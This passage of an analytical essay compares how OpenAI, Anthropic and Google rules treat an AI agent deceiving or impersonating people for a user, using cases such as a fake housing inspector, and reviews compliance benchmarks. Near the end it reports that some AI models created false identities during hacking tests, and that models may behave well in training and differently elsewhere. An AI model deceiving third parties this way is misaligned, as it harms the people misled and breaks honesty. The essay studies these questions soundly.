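Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on character and judgment than on ranked rules, but it is stricter about lying. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. This rules out white lies, as well as true statements chosen to create a false impression. Anthropic describes honesty as close to an absolute limit on Claude's behaviour, but doesn't list it as one.

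The norm covers what Claude sincerely asserts. Role-play set up by a user and persuasive essays written on request don't count as lying, because Claude isn't vouching for what the text says. Claude can therefore write a corrupt inspector's dialogue for a novel, but the norm would apply if Claude phoned the landlord and presented the same lines as true.

Operators, Anthropic's term for companies that build products on Claude, may give it another name and personality and tell it to keep information confidential. For example, Claude could go by Fred and decline to discuss which model Fred runs on. But it shouldn't deny being Claude, and claiming to be unsure whether it is Claude would break the honesty norm. It also shouldn't deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even if the operator has told it to.

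The constitution also covers people whose instructions Claude doesn't follow. If Claude negotiates for Alex, it doesn't represent the landlord's interests, but it should still be honest and considerate towards him. The constitution's standards for a conscientious professional include not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf. Rule 4.1 sets a similar standard for lawyers, although Anthropic's version leaves less room for bluffing. Claude could keep the $1,100 minimum secret, but probably shouldn't say that Alex would never accept less than $1,400.

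OpenAI and Anthropic both let a user set up a pretence, but they differ on whether the user's permission covers other people. OpenAI lets a user's explicit instruction override the default that protects other people. Under Anthropic's norm, a user who asks for role-play has agreed to hear something false, but that consent doesn't extend to anyone else.

### Rules for the customer

A model can follow its behaviour document while its user breaks the usage policy. OpenAI tells the model to accept the Fred instruction "without trying to police the truth", then warns that using the model's output to mislead others may violate the usage policies. So the model might send a misleading letter for Alex, and OpenAI might then close Alex's account, but that would do little to help the landlord if he has already paid.

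Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in September 2025, prohibits fraud and forbids customers from using Claude to convince people that they are talking to a human when they aren't. The fake inspector's phone call to the landlord would break both rules, because it is a deception for money and the landlord would think the caller was a person.

Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI is more specific about false authority. If the aim is to deceive, the December 2024 version bans impersonating a person, living or dead, without disclosure, and making misleading claims of expertise in sensitive fields such as health, law and government services. These bans cover most of the deposit agent's poses, including its impersonation of the landlord's mother, which the FTC's rule doesn't cover.

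Google prohibits impersonation "in order to deceive," which distinguishes an Elvis impersonator from a fraudster without listing every acceptable impersonation. But a policy for customers works best when someone reports violations, and a landlord fooled by an AI agent posing as an inspector won't report it.

### Four requests

Under OpenAI's rules, the model first checks whether a higher rule forbids the request. If none does, it checks whether complying would mislead anybody and whether the user has explicitly asked for that. Under Anthropic's rules, the main question is whether Claude would be sincerely telling something false to a person who hasn't agreed to the pretence. In every case in the table, the user has explicitly asked for the pose.

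| Request | Does a higher OpenAI rule forbid it? | OpenAI's likely answer | Whom would Claude deceive? | Anthropic's likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A satirical speech by a minister | No | Write it | Nobody, if the satire is obvious | Write it |
| A Santa call to a child | No | Make the call | The child | Unclear |
| A letter from an invented lawyer | Probably, since posing as a lawyer is often illegal | Refuse | The landlord | Refuse |
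| A call from a false housing inspector | Depends on local law and on what "illicit" covers | Probably refuse | The landlord | Refuse |

*The satirical minister* is close to OpenAI's example of made-up statistics. The answer changes if the user wants a speech to frighten pensioners in one town into voting a certain way, because a root rule forbids content made to manipulate the politics of a particular group, even if the user calls it satire. It also changes if an agent posts the speech on a realistic copy of the ministry's website. It's unclear from OpenAI's example whether the model has to make sure that readers recognise the joke, so a cautious agent should label the speech as satire when it publishes the text itself.

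*The Santa call* is easy under OpenAI's rules. The father has explicitly asked for the deception, and the tooth fairy example suggests that OpenAI would like the magic to survive. (In Europe, the AI Act's disclosure duty might require an awkward opening line.)

Anthropic's rules don't clearly allow or forbid Claude to call a girl as Santa at her father's request. Her father set up the role-play, but she sincerely believes in Santa. The norm against white lies seems to forbid the call, though its exception for role-play might allow it if a parent can consent for a child. If she asks, "Are you a robot?", Claude shouldn't say no. Claude could avoid the problem by writing a script for her father or an uncle to read. Still, forbidding the call seems too strict, given her father's consent.

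*The invented lawyer* shows how much OpenAI's answer depends on the law. Alex's explicit instruction removes the default against lying and gives the agent the authorisation it needs to deceive. The higher rules still require the model to refuse, and it should offer to write an honest letter instead. If Alex hadn't mentioned a lawyer, the agent rules alone would forbid inventing one.

Suppose, though, that Alex falsely says a lawyer friend has agreed to sign the letter. OpenAI tells the model to assume good intentions and not to question users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. The model could still ask for the friend's approval of the final letter, because that is an ordinary check before putting somebody's name on a document, not a question about Alex's intent. A real lawyer would want that check, and Claude could make it too.

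*The false housing inspector* is surprisingly complicated under OpenAI's text, though it ought to be the easiest case. The laws on posing as an official may not clearly cover a private call in a city department's name. The model could still treat the request as illicit or as a scam, but a tenant would answer that they are only collecting a debt. The better reading is that the model should refuse, because the pretence works by frightening the landlord with a false threat of punishment, though no sentence in the 2025 version directly requires this. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude doesn't have to research local law. It shouldn't make the call, because it would be deceiving the landlord.

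The message posing as the landlord's dead mother is an even harder case for OpenAI. It may be legal, and she was neither an official nor a professional. In the 2025 version of the Spec, the rule against harassing individuals is also a user-level default, which an explicit instruction can override if no other principle forbids the result. So Alex could override both of the rules that most obviously protect the landlord. The new value of care may stop the message, but a rule that users can't override would be better.

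### Do models follow their rules?

OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to meet these documents' aims, but training is imperfect. OpenAI describes the Spec as a target that is usually up to three months ahead of its models. It also admits that training sometimes teaches behaviour the Spec forbids, and that a model may do the right thing in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

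In March 2026 OpenAI published test scenarios based on the Spec. OpenAI reports that its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance, and did better than older models on honesty and transparency. A score of 86% would mean failing about one scenario in seven. OpenAI wrote both the rules and the test, and part of the improvement comes from judging old models by rules that didn't exist when OpenAI trained them.

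An outside test, *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave lower figures for an earlier generation of models. It turned three companies' published rules into 118 statements, and GPT-4.1 wrote 20 prompts for each. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged whether the answers complied, so the three models in the table were partly grading themselves.

| Company | Model | Rules | Average compliance |
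|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Constitution from 2023 | 84% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | Model Spec from 2025 | 74% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Rules for Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot | 64% |

The paper's introduction gives 79% for GPT-4.1 instead of 74%. The companies' scores aren't directly comparable, because a company with vaguer or easier rules can score higher. Ahmed and colleagues also chose prompts that would produce both good and bad answers, so 74% doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 broke a rule in a quarter of ordinary conversations. The scores also differed between the judge models, with Gemini relatively lenient and GPT-4.1 relatively harsh.

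Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 both followed their makers' rules less consistently than the models before them. All of these models and the version of the constitution that Ahmed and colleagues used are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how well Claude follows the 2026 honesty norm.

Average compliance is also weak evidence of how well a model follows any single rule. If a model passes 17 of the 20 prompts on lying, it scores 85%, but its true pass rate on similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 95%. And a general prompt about lying may not involve an agent that can make phone calls and has a reason to impersonate someone.

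The closest evidence on impersonation comes from tests designed for other purposes. Huang and colleagues' agents rarely made false statements, but they had instructions to be truthful. At least two of Anthropic's models created false identities during hacking tests. So a strict written rule doesn't guarantee that an agent under pressure to finish a task will be honest.

A better test would give an agent two versions of the deposit case, one where the user asks only for the money and one where the user explicitly asks for a fake inspector. OpenAI's default mainly addresses the first, and its higher rules have to cover the second. A combined score could hide the fact that a model never poses as an official on its own but always does so when asked.

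### Should users be able to override honesty?

OpenAI's main argument for letting users override its defaults is that training models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". People disagree about white lies, bluffing and Santa Claus, and OpenAI would be imposing one answer on hundreds of millions of users, including in places whose customs it may not understand.

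Fiction supports this argument much less than it seems to, because a novelist can use a model that writes lies without needing it to tell them to strangers. Anthropic's norm allows Claude to write a villain's lies for a novel without letting users have Claude deceive other people.

Lawful pretexts are a better reason to let agents deceive people. A fair-housing group might want an agent to phone letting agencies posing as an ordinary flat hunter, which American courts let human testers do. OpenAI's rules can allow this, because the group would explicitly authorise a deception that breaks no law. A strict reading of Anthropic's constitution forbids it, because Claude would be deceiving whoever answered the phone. Claude could still plan the calls and analyse the results while people did the talking, but the group couldn't make hundreds of calls cheaply.

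The argument against allowing this is that the person being deceived never agreed to it. Respect for Alex's autonomy is a good reason to let Alex decide what Alex hears, so nobody else has much reason to object if Alex wants the agent to play a stern judge or keep a birthday present secret. But it is a poor reason to let Alex decide what the landlord believes, because the landlord's own autonomy is at stake when he chooses whether to pay. OpenAI can give users its own power over the model, but it can't give them a right to deceive the landlord, because it never had that right.

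Requiring an explicit instruction also fails to stop fraudsters, who will simply give one. It does stop the agent from inventing an inspector for an honest user who only wanted the money back. OpenAI can reply that its higher rules exist for fraudsters, which is convincing for plainly criminal requests. But those rules are least certain where the law has gaps, as it does for a city inspector or a dead mother.

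OpenAI could fix much of this without abandoning its system of levels. It could split the rule against lying, leaving the part about deceiving users where it is and moving the part about deceiving third parties up to system level. Alex could still ask the AI to play a stern judge, but couldn't send the judge's ruling to the landlord as a real one. Only OpenAI can change a system rule, but it could grant exceptions to fair-housing groups, or to security firms whose clients have agreed to a test. Parents would also need a standing exception to send their children messages from Santa.

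This would require OpenAI to decide which groups deserve an exception, and a small charity might wait months for permission that a human volunteer making the same phone call wouldn't need. OpenAI would also have to make some of the moral judgments it wants to avoid. But it already does this when it forbids users to get help with a forged signature, and an AI posing as an inspector isn't obviously a harder case.
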